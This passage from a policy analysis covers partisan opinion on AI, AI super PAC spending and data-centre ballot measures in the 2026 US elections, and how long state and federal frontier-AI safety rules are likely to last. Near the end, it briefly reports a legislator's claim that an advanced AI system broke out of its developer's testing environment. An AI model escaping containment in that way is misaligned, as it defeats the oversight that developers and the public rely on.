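| Rules | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 53% | 77% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 |
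| Rules | Regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation | 77% | 83% | 6 | Balara, May 2026 |
| Data centres | Oppose new ones "in your area" | 38% | 57% | 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 |
| Data centres | Oppose building them in their community | 52% | 76% | 24 | Talking Points Memo, August 2026 |

The two parties were about equally concerned about AI in June 2025, partly because their views were moving in opposite directions. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent among Democrats, and fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent among Republicans. The Annenberg survey suggests that Democrats had become the more worried party by early 2026, although it asked a different question. According to Jacobson and colleagues, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that Democrats were more supportive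 than Republicans of developing AI, so the parties have already changed places once.

The share of adults with little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly was 59 per cent in both 2024 and 2026, but this stable average hid partisan sorting. The gap between the parties grew from one point to 12, as Republicans became more trusting and Democrats less.

Views also depend on the company. Axios reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris poll was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. Anthropic's scores in the two parties differed by only one point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove limits on military and surveillance uses of its AI. If Republicans had followed the administration, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did.

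After the presidency changed parties, Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI and Democrats became less so. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61 per cent for Republicans and 74 per cent for Democrats. Many people were probably judging the president's party more than the ability of federal agencies. In a March 2025 Pew survey, Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54 per cent) than the United States (36 per cent).

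The 24-point gap on whether the government has done "too little" partly reflects the same loyalties, since respondents were judging the government's record. Republicans who did not choose "too little" mostly said the amount of regulation was about right. Only 7 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats said the government had done too much, so a political backlash against AI regulation would have had little public support in early 2026. But the question named no particular rule, and the state legislators had also agreed more readily on general aims than on strong tools. In the Fox News poll, about 60 per cent of Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 60 per cent of Republicans wanted it to act alone.

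The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes AI regulation as the least polarized of eight issues in one comparison. Respondents said whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled each issue better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 75 points on the economy but 66 on prescription drug prices, only one point wider than on AI. Naming two rival politicians seems to have divided people much more than asking about regulation directly, though only an experiment could confirm that.

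### Where party leaders and AI companies stood

Before the 2026 elections, most members of Congress had not split along party lines on AI safety. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that used votes and public statements to rate every member from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). Republicans and Democrats had similar average scores on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

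The Trump administration favoured rapid development. At an international AI summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. After Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order asking advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework. One of those advisers, the investor David Sacks, had argued that the country should help its AI companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". In August 2026 Trump wrote that a community would refuse data centres only if it wanted to be "backwards and poor".

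Some Republicans disagreed with this approach. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said AI worked "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and would give power to a rich elite. Republicans like Hawley can support AI rules without adopting Democratic arguments because they present AI companies as a threat to workers and families. This may help explain why the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress did not differ much on regulation.

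Democrats campaigned against technology companies far more in 2026 than before. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of these companies, found advertising on "tech accountability" in 136 federal and governors' races. It had found only two Democratic advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Most of the new advertisements were about the cost of living, data centres or corruption, but some warned of AI's dangers or promised to protect children.

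The companies were divided too. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, wanted light regulation and a single national law. Its largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival network, Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards and support from both parties.

The heads of several laboratories backed a slowdown in September 2026, which brought their positions closer together. In November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei called for laws requiring outside testing and letting the government block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. Sacks, a prominent adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules for their own benefit. Republican voters could now hear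 him describe safety rules as a trick by big companies, an argument that might also appeal to Republicans like Hawley.

### How voters could sort by party

If party leaders disagree publicly about AI safety, voters could follow their own party's leaders and split along party lines, as they did on climate change. They might eventually judge a safety test or an incident report mainly by who proposed it.

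The party that voters oppose can also influence their views. Merkley and Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), argue that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians, who appeared often in climate coverage. If Democrats become the main voices for AI safety in the news, their support could turn some Republicans against rules they would otherwise have accepted, even if Republican leaders do not campaign against those rules.

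The dispute over data centres could make AI safety rules a partisan issue. Voters who learn that Democrats want to restrict data centres and Republicans want to build them might assume that the parties divide the same way over testing powerful models. Attitudes to AI companies could have a similar effect. Anthropic funds campaigns in favour of safety rules and has argued publicly with the Trump administration. If Republicans came to see it as an opponent, they might distrust the rules it supports. The small gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views of Anthropic suggests that this had not happened by May 2026.

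An experiment by Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, tested how voters react when a party label accompanies a position on AI. It was part of a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption of state AI laws. Each person considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their own district. They then learned that the candidate supported one of three policies:

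- making AI companies liable for harm to children
- limiting state AI regulation
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

The survey gave each candidate a party and a policy at random, then asked people whether the policy made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability for companies that harm children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Harris voters disliked the other two policies. Trump voters were roughly neutral about them nationally, but those in strongly Republican states reacted badly to Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation.

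The result on children's safety suggests that voters do not treat every AI rule as belonging to one party. The evidence on state regulation is weaker. Two parties, three policies, three groups of states and two kinds of voter make 36 combinations:

6,200 / 36 ≈ 172 people per combination

Most of the extra interviews were in Republican states, so the samples from other states were probably smaller. Toscano and Stone divided the country into three groups of states only after noticing unexpected differences, which makes a chance result more likely. As they acknowledge, people are also poor at predicting what would change their vote.

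The experiment also tested how a policy changes views of a candidate. Sorting mostly involves the reverse, where a party's endorsement changes views of a policy. To test that, researchers could describe the same safety rule to everyone, telling some people that Trump supports it, others that leading Democrats do, and the rest nothing about its supporters. The survey included half of such a test, showing people statements by Hawley, Sacks, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Andreessen and Pope Leo XIV without naming any of them. Hawley's statement won 44 per cent agreement and Sacks's 35 per cent. Nobody saw the statements with names attached, so the effect of the names is unknown.

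### AI money in the 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) reports that they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by 6 November, and calls the result the party's largest congressional landslide in half a century.

AI companies and their critics paid for part of the campaign through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a total of $72.3 million, based on another tracker. Groups favouring stronger safeguards or tougher treatment of AI companies spent $44.4 million of that, so supporters of light regulation did not outspend their opponents,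 at least through super PACs.

A much larger figure, $250 million, includes money from cryptocurrency companies. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) separates the two industries race by race. In Ohio, for example, the $64 million that groups spent to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate came from crypto. Brown won, but his victory is poor evidence about the power of AI money.

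The most expensive contest between the AI networks was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

In the general election, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the AI money did. The table counts the general-election candidates Gage names for each network. It leaves out Leading the Future's other wins, which were in safe seats.

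| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for lighter regulation | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First, for stronger safeguards | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The networks supported opposing candidates in one Florida district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The winning Democrats also included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law.

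Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. All ten of those candidates lost, or 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted, is counted twice. The losses don't prove that support from AI companies had become a liability, because nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

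### Votes on data centres

The local ballot measures give better evidence of voters' views on data centres, because they did not ask voters to choose a party. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports 41 such measures in ten states, of which the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The side opposing development lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centres and other large projects.

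Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while others banned all of them. In a poll the month before, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at a *Newsweek* event that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. This is consistent with the August poll, in which a small majority even of Republicans opposed a local data centre. However, opponents are most likely to organise a ballot measure where a company wants to build and many residents are already angry, so a similar national vote would probably have been closer.

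The votes were also more about land, water, noise and electricity than about dangerous AI. In focus groups that Mills describes, some people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody worked, and a few wondered whether they would lead to more surveillance. A voter could reject a data centre for any of these reasons and have no opinion on how a company should test a powerful model. The public backlash against AI was strong, but it did not automatically increase support for safety rules.

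### AI or the Democratic wave?

Polls on how much AI mattered in the election gave very different but compatible results, because a voter can call many issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions an October NBC poll in which only 3 per cent named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI drove 1 per cent of votes, the lowest share of any issue it offered.

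A rough calculation shows how much a small group might matter. Suppose that 3 per cent of voters decided entirely on data centres, and that 80 per cent of them chose a Democrat when they would otherwise have split evenly. The Democratic margin would rise by:

0.03 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

That could decide a close race but could not produce a landslide by itself. The true effect could be larger if data centres also influenced people who gave another main reason, such as the cost of living. *Reason* points out that voters' main concern about data centres was the price of electricity.

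Several facts suggest that data centres played a larger role. Democrats who had taken a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in closely contested areas, though an advocacy group publicised that poll. Campaigns also spent heavily on the issue, with advertising on data centres totalling $173 million, according to Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026).

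Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats had scores marking them as strong supporters of AI. This count is hard to interpret without the scores of Republicans who kept their seats, because if 80 per cent of all House Republicans had similar scores, a random group of 15 would include about 12 who did. In the Senate, two of the first five Republicans to lose had such scores.

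The evidence from advertising suggests the opposite. Reason reports that Democrats who made data centres prominent in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Democrats may have gained little by mentioning data centres because Republicans had also turned against them. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, for instance, grew more sceptical of them as the election approached and still lost. Candidates may also have used the issue most in districts that were hard to win, in which case their weaker results would not mean that the advertisements failed.

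CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one in their own community, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For many of them, dislike of data centres did not outweigh party loyalty. A more convincing test of whether data centres changed votes would compare the swing to Democrats in places where a company had proposed one with the swing in similar places where no company had.

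Politicians are unlikely to wait for such a test. Tech Oversight told Democrats before the vote that they had "potentially found a winning message", and Talking Points Memo argues that the party now has an electoral reason to put AI regulation on the new Congress's agenda. Even if data centres changed few votes, Democrats who believe the issue won them the election could tie AI more closely to their party, which would give Republican voters a clearer cue to take the other side.

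## How long current AI safety rules are likely to last

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, though three states have passed their own. The Trump administration relies on an executive order and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. The EU has one broad law but has postponed parts of it. Removing some of these rules would take votes in several institutions, but a president could cancel others alone.

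### The rules in December 2026

California's first attempt failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He signed a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit their models' risks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047.

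New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws, but it is the first to require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that the annual audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit and framework duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

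President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, giving the government access up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

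The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. No law specifically protects it, and Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* points out that CAISI's work under the June order depends on money from Congress.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

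| Rule | Legal form | Main duty | Who can undo it | Likely defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law, in force | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | 21 of 40 senators, 41 of 80 assembly members and the governor, or Congress | State Democrats, AI safety groups |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | 32 of 63 senators, 76 of 150 assembly members and the governor, or Congress | State Democrats, AI safety groups |
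| Illinois's SB 315 | State law, from January 2027 | The same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | 30 of 59 senators, 60 of 118 representatives and the governor, or Congress | Legislators in both parties, AI safety groups |
| June 2026 order | Executive order | None for companies, since reviews are voluntary | The president alone | Security officials |
| Export controls on a model | Commerce Department decision under existing law | Stop supplying the model | The Commerce Department or the president | Security officials |
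| CAISI | Office within a department | None for companies | The Commerce Department, or Congress by withholding money | Security officials, some AI companies |
| EU AI Act | EU law, partly in force | Test the most capable models and report serious incidents | A Commission proposal, a majority in the Parliament, and 15 of 27 governments representing 65% of the population | Consumer groups, many members of the Parliament |

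The state votes suggest that AI safety bills had more bipartisan support in Illinois than in California. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29 to 8 in the California Senate, where Democrats held 30 seats and Republicans 10, so the vote seems to have split along party lines. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. Democrats held 40 seats, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted for the bill.

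### The fight over preemption

The three state legislatures are unlikely to repeal their laws soon, because Democrats control all of them. Preemption by Congress is a greater threat to these laws.

Republican leaders first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws through a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Fewer senators wanted state regulation than the vote suggests. A compromise between Republicans had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

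*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language again in November 2025, this time hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) published a letter to congressional leaders opposing the plan, and Congress left the language out of the bill.

Trump then tried to act without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. In an order signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut some states with "onerous" laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's by implication.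 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws.

EPIC may well be right, but federal pressure can weaken a state law before a court rules on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado companies and Polis had wanted to revise the act for some time.

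Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change in Congress's debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Until then the White House had mostly dismissed warnings about national security and concentrated on preempting state laws.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people used them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million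 a day. The draft also provided for audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

Accounts of the draft disagreed about the three state safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. But a document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, said the laws would be "federalized", and the draft made no distinction between that and preemption. Trahan's own account is the better guide. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. States can go beyond the federal rule under a floor but not under a ceiling.

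Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that it would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas:

- transparency about catastrophic risk
- outside auditing and verification
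- incident reporting

It cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing duties, but naming the three laws suggests that the sponsors wanted to replace them. Laws protecting children and rules on how people use AI would survive. These exemptions were enough to win over one earlier critic, the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

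The federal duties would be stricter than the state ones in several ways. The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, or $30 million for a 30-day violation, while Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier with continuous access to their records. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. But Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that the bill gives employees no way to report violations, whereas the California and Illinois laws protect employees who report them.

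After the November elections, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws stand. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the mixture of state laws to continue but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

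The new numbers make a federal ceiling difficult. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 in the Senate. Republicans who all wanted a ceiling would still need:

in the House: 218 − 176 = 42 Democrats

in the Senate, where it takes 60 votes to end debate: 60 − 46 = 14 Democrats

Democrats would have a similar problem passing a stricter law. They would need six Republican senators to end debate, and then Trump's signature. To override a veto, they would need 31 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The most likely result before 2029 is therefore either no federal law or one that both parties can accept.

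### How the earlier conditions apply

Cross-party support helped Germany's nuclear exit survive changes of government. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by Obernolte and Trahan in Bloomberg Government, similarly argues that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. SB 315 comes closest to meeting this condition. California's law does not meet it, but Republicans would have to win far more seats there to repeal the law.

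Trump's June order is the easiest to undo. He revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A Democrat elected in 2028 could revoke Trump's order too, though security officials might argue for keeping early access to models under another name.

CAISI is a partial exception to this pattern. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it but changed its name and priorities. The American review of new chemicals has also lasted as a routine procedure, but it is based on a 1976 law. The June draft would have given CAISI a legal basis and $300 million. Without a law like that, CAISI could lose its staff even if it continues to exist.

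Companies have little reason to seek repeal of rules that cost them little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that followed industry practice became law. SB 53 is probably less likely to be repealed because the leading developers had already published safety frameworks before it required them to. Nuclear bans lasted partly because nobody wanted to build reactors, but AI companies release models every few months, so they will notice if any duty becomes expensive.

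Rules that threaten a product already in use tend to meet resistance sooner. France abandoned its plan to cut nuclear power after eight years. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. The Commerce Department could use the same power again, but businesses that depend on a model will object whenever they lose access to it. The FRONTIER Act would limit that power by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

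The history of GM labelling suggests that a state law is more likely to be preempted when it raises costs for national companies, as Vermont's did in 2016. The three AI laws affect a much larger market, since lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). The laws are also easier to comply with because they are similar. A developer that reports every critical incident within 72 hours meets both the New York and California deadlines, and one safety framework can serve all three states with small changes. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the states have in effect set a national standard.

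The Illinois audit requirement is the part most likely to cause trouble, since neither of the other states has one and it has not yet taken effect. Colorado weakened its law before the main duties took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before companies had to comply. At that stage, a delay takes nothing away from an established enforcement office, and companies that have not yet paid to comply benefit most. The short postponement of the American reporting rule for nanomaterials in 2017 offers some support for counting whether a rule has taken effect as an additional condition.

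Letting member states opt out helped the EU settle its dispute over growing GM crops. Floor preemption, in which federal law sets only a minimum, would similarly let states adopt stricter AI rules. But someone would have to decide whether a state's law was stricter than the federal one. A state law that required faster reports but no audit might be stricter in one respect and weaker in another, and companies would probably take the question to court.

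State enforcement could also help keep a federal law enforced under a hostile president. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) compares the June draft with the Clean Air Act, under which states and the federal government share responsibility. If the Justice Department stopped bringing cases, state attorneys general could still bring them. The FRONTIER Act kept this arrangement for its audit and reporting duties but left emergency orders entirely to the commerce secretary.

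### The comparison with GM protests

Supporters of a pause in AI development have drawn encouragement from the European GM campaigns, because small groups of protesters won a halt to approvals there against rich companies. But the GM campaigners had allies in several governments, and when protests about catastrophic risks from AI began in 2023, hardly any politicians in power supported a pause.

By 2026, AI safety campaigners had many more allies. Three governors had signed safety laws, and members of both parties had sponsored a bill that would let the government suspend a dangerous model. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Fiefia campaigned against the influence of AI money and won a state Senate seat. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will enter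 the House in January and can vote on whether federal law should preempt SB 53.

These allies mostly want testing, disclosure and emergency powers. Dario Amodei and the other company leaders who backed a slowdown did not ask for the general moratorium that protesters want. AI campaigners therefore now have political allies on safety rules but still mostly lack them for a pause.

New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added audits. These laws count against another objection to the comparison, that American states would not follow European governments in pushing one another towards stricter rules because AI companies could move. Moving does not exempt a company from duties that apply wherever it offers its models. The objection may still hold for limits on training, which no state has adopted and which a company could more easily escape by training elsewhere.

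The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also appealed to a recent event. Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Houchin had backed the draft seven weeks earlier, so the incident cannot explain why the bill existed, but it may have helped the sponsors argue for it. This resembles the Belgian finding that intense coverage more often speeds up action politicians have already planned than prompts new action.

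Even with more allies, AI campaigners have a harder task than GM campaigners did in 1999. GM products needed permission before sale in Europe, so delay helped the campaigners. An American company generally needs no permission to release a model, so it benefits when Congress is slow to act.

### Anger at data centres and rules for models

Public anger at AI will probably restrict data centres sooner than it restricts dangerous models. A data centre needs land, planning permission and a grid connection, so residents can oppose it before a county board or on a local ballot, and they can see whether they succeeded. No similar local institution controls the training of a model, and voters cannot see whether a safety test was adequate.

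Limits on data centres may slow AI development a little by raising costs and delaying construction, but they do not require anyone to test a model. A company refused permission to build in Ohio can also build in another state or country. Similarly, when Mendocino County banned the growing of GM crops in 2004, farmers elsewhere kept growing them.

Politicians could use the anger to pass broader laws, and some Democrats want to. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* predicted a brief opportunity for legislation after the midterms, followed by political chaos once primaries begin. If so, supporters of safety rules have until about the end of 2027 to turn general concern about AI into votes for a specific bill. A bill that combined model testing with restrictions on data centres would be popular with many Democrats but lose Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

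### How AI differs

Because of the rivalry with China, opponents of AI regulation can argue that slowing an American company strengthens a Chinese one. Opponents of GM labels never had that argument. But American courts and states restricted nuclear power during the cold war, even though both sides were using reactors to display their technology. National security can also be a reason for controls, as with the June order and the action against Anthropic's models. Rules that officials can defend as protection against foreign attackers may therefore last longer than rules about discrimination, even when both impose similar costs.

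People also use AI much more directly than they used nuclear power or GM soya. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. European shoppers saw no benefit in GM soya and lost nothing when supermarkets removed it, but people who use a chatbot every day would notice a ban immediately. This makes a broad ban less likely. It has little effect on rules requiring audits or incident reports, which users rarely see, and could even help such rules, since people who rely on a product have a reason to want it tested.

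The speed of change is a more serious problem for anyone drawing lessons from the other technologies. A nuclear rule could stay relevant for 30 years because reactors changed slowly. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose that developers need half as many operations each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take, four years later:

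10²⁶ / 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A law could remain in force unchanged but fail to cover a model that is far below its threshold and just as dangerous as the models it covers. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates each year, though only the legislature can adopt them. A three-year freeze on state laws would have mattered much more for AI than for food labels.

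Unlike most earlier industries, AI companies are asking for rules while their technology is still new. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI supports matching state laws as a step towards a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It writes that democratic governments should make critical decisions about safety, "not solely" the laboratories. This support makes repeal less likely in the short run. But the food industry also accepted compulsory GM disclosure in 2016, once it was the condition for getting a single national rule. The AI companies' support will be tested when a rule delays an important model or reveals something embarrassing.

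### Predictions that could fail

The predictions below assume that the conditions from the earlier technologies apply at least roughly to AI. The probabilities are judgements, not calculations from data.

| Backlash | Prediction | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against AI | At least three states pass new laws limiting large data centres or ending their tax breaks | 31 December 2027 | 85% |
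| Against AI | No state gives officials the power to block the training or release of a frontier model | 31 December 2027 | 80% |
| Against AI | Congress does not create such a power either | 31 December 2027 | 70% |
| Against AI regulation | Congress does not cancel the three state safety laws without replacing their main duties | 3 January 2029 | 95% |
| Against AI regulation | Large developers in Illinois become subject to a compulsory annual audit, under state or federal law, without a delay | 1 January 2028 | 60% |
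| Against AI regulation | The next president revokes or replaces the June 2026 order | 20 January 2030 | 80% |
| Against AI regulation | The EU still requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2028 | 90% |
| Against AI regulation | The party gap on putting public protection ahead of innovation, 6 points in May 2026, reaches 20 points in a comparable poll | 31 December 2028 | 40% |

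The first three rows together describe anger that produces limits on data centres but not on dangerous models. If they were independent, the chance that all three came true would be:

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

The true chance is probably a little higher because the second and third predictions are likely to succeed or fail together, since a serious accident could make both fail. Even so, the full pattern is at best slightly more likely than not. The main reasons to doubt it are the company leaders' calls for a power to block risky training and the sponsors' interest in emergency orders.

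If Congress creates a power to block models, the timing will help show why. If the law passes soon after an accident, with support from both parties, that would suggest the accident mattered more than a long period of hostile coverage. A law passed after months of hostile coverage and no accident would be better evidence that the press influenced Congress, especially if leaders of both parties had opposed the power when the coverage began.

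The last row is about the risk that opinion divides along party lines. A 20-point gap between the parties would not remove any rule by itself, and majorities in both might still favour protection. But it would give Republicans more reason to vote for preemption if they regained Congress in 2028. The state laws would then be at much greater risk than they are now, particularly if the AI companies had also stopped supporting them.
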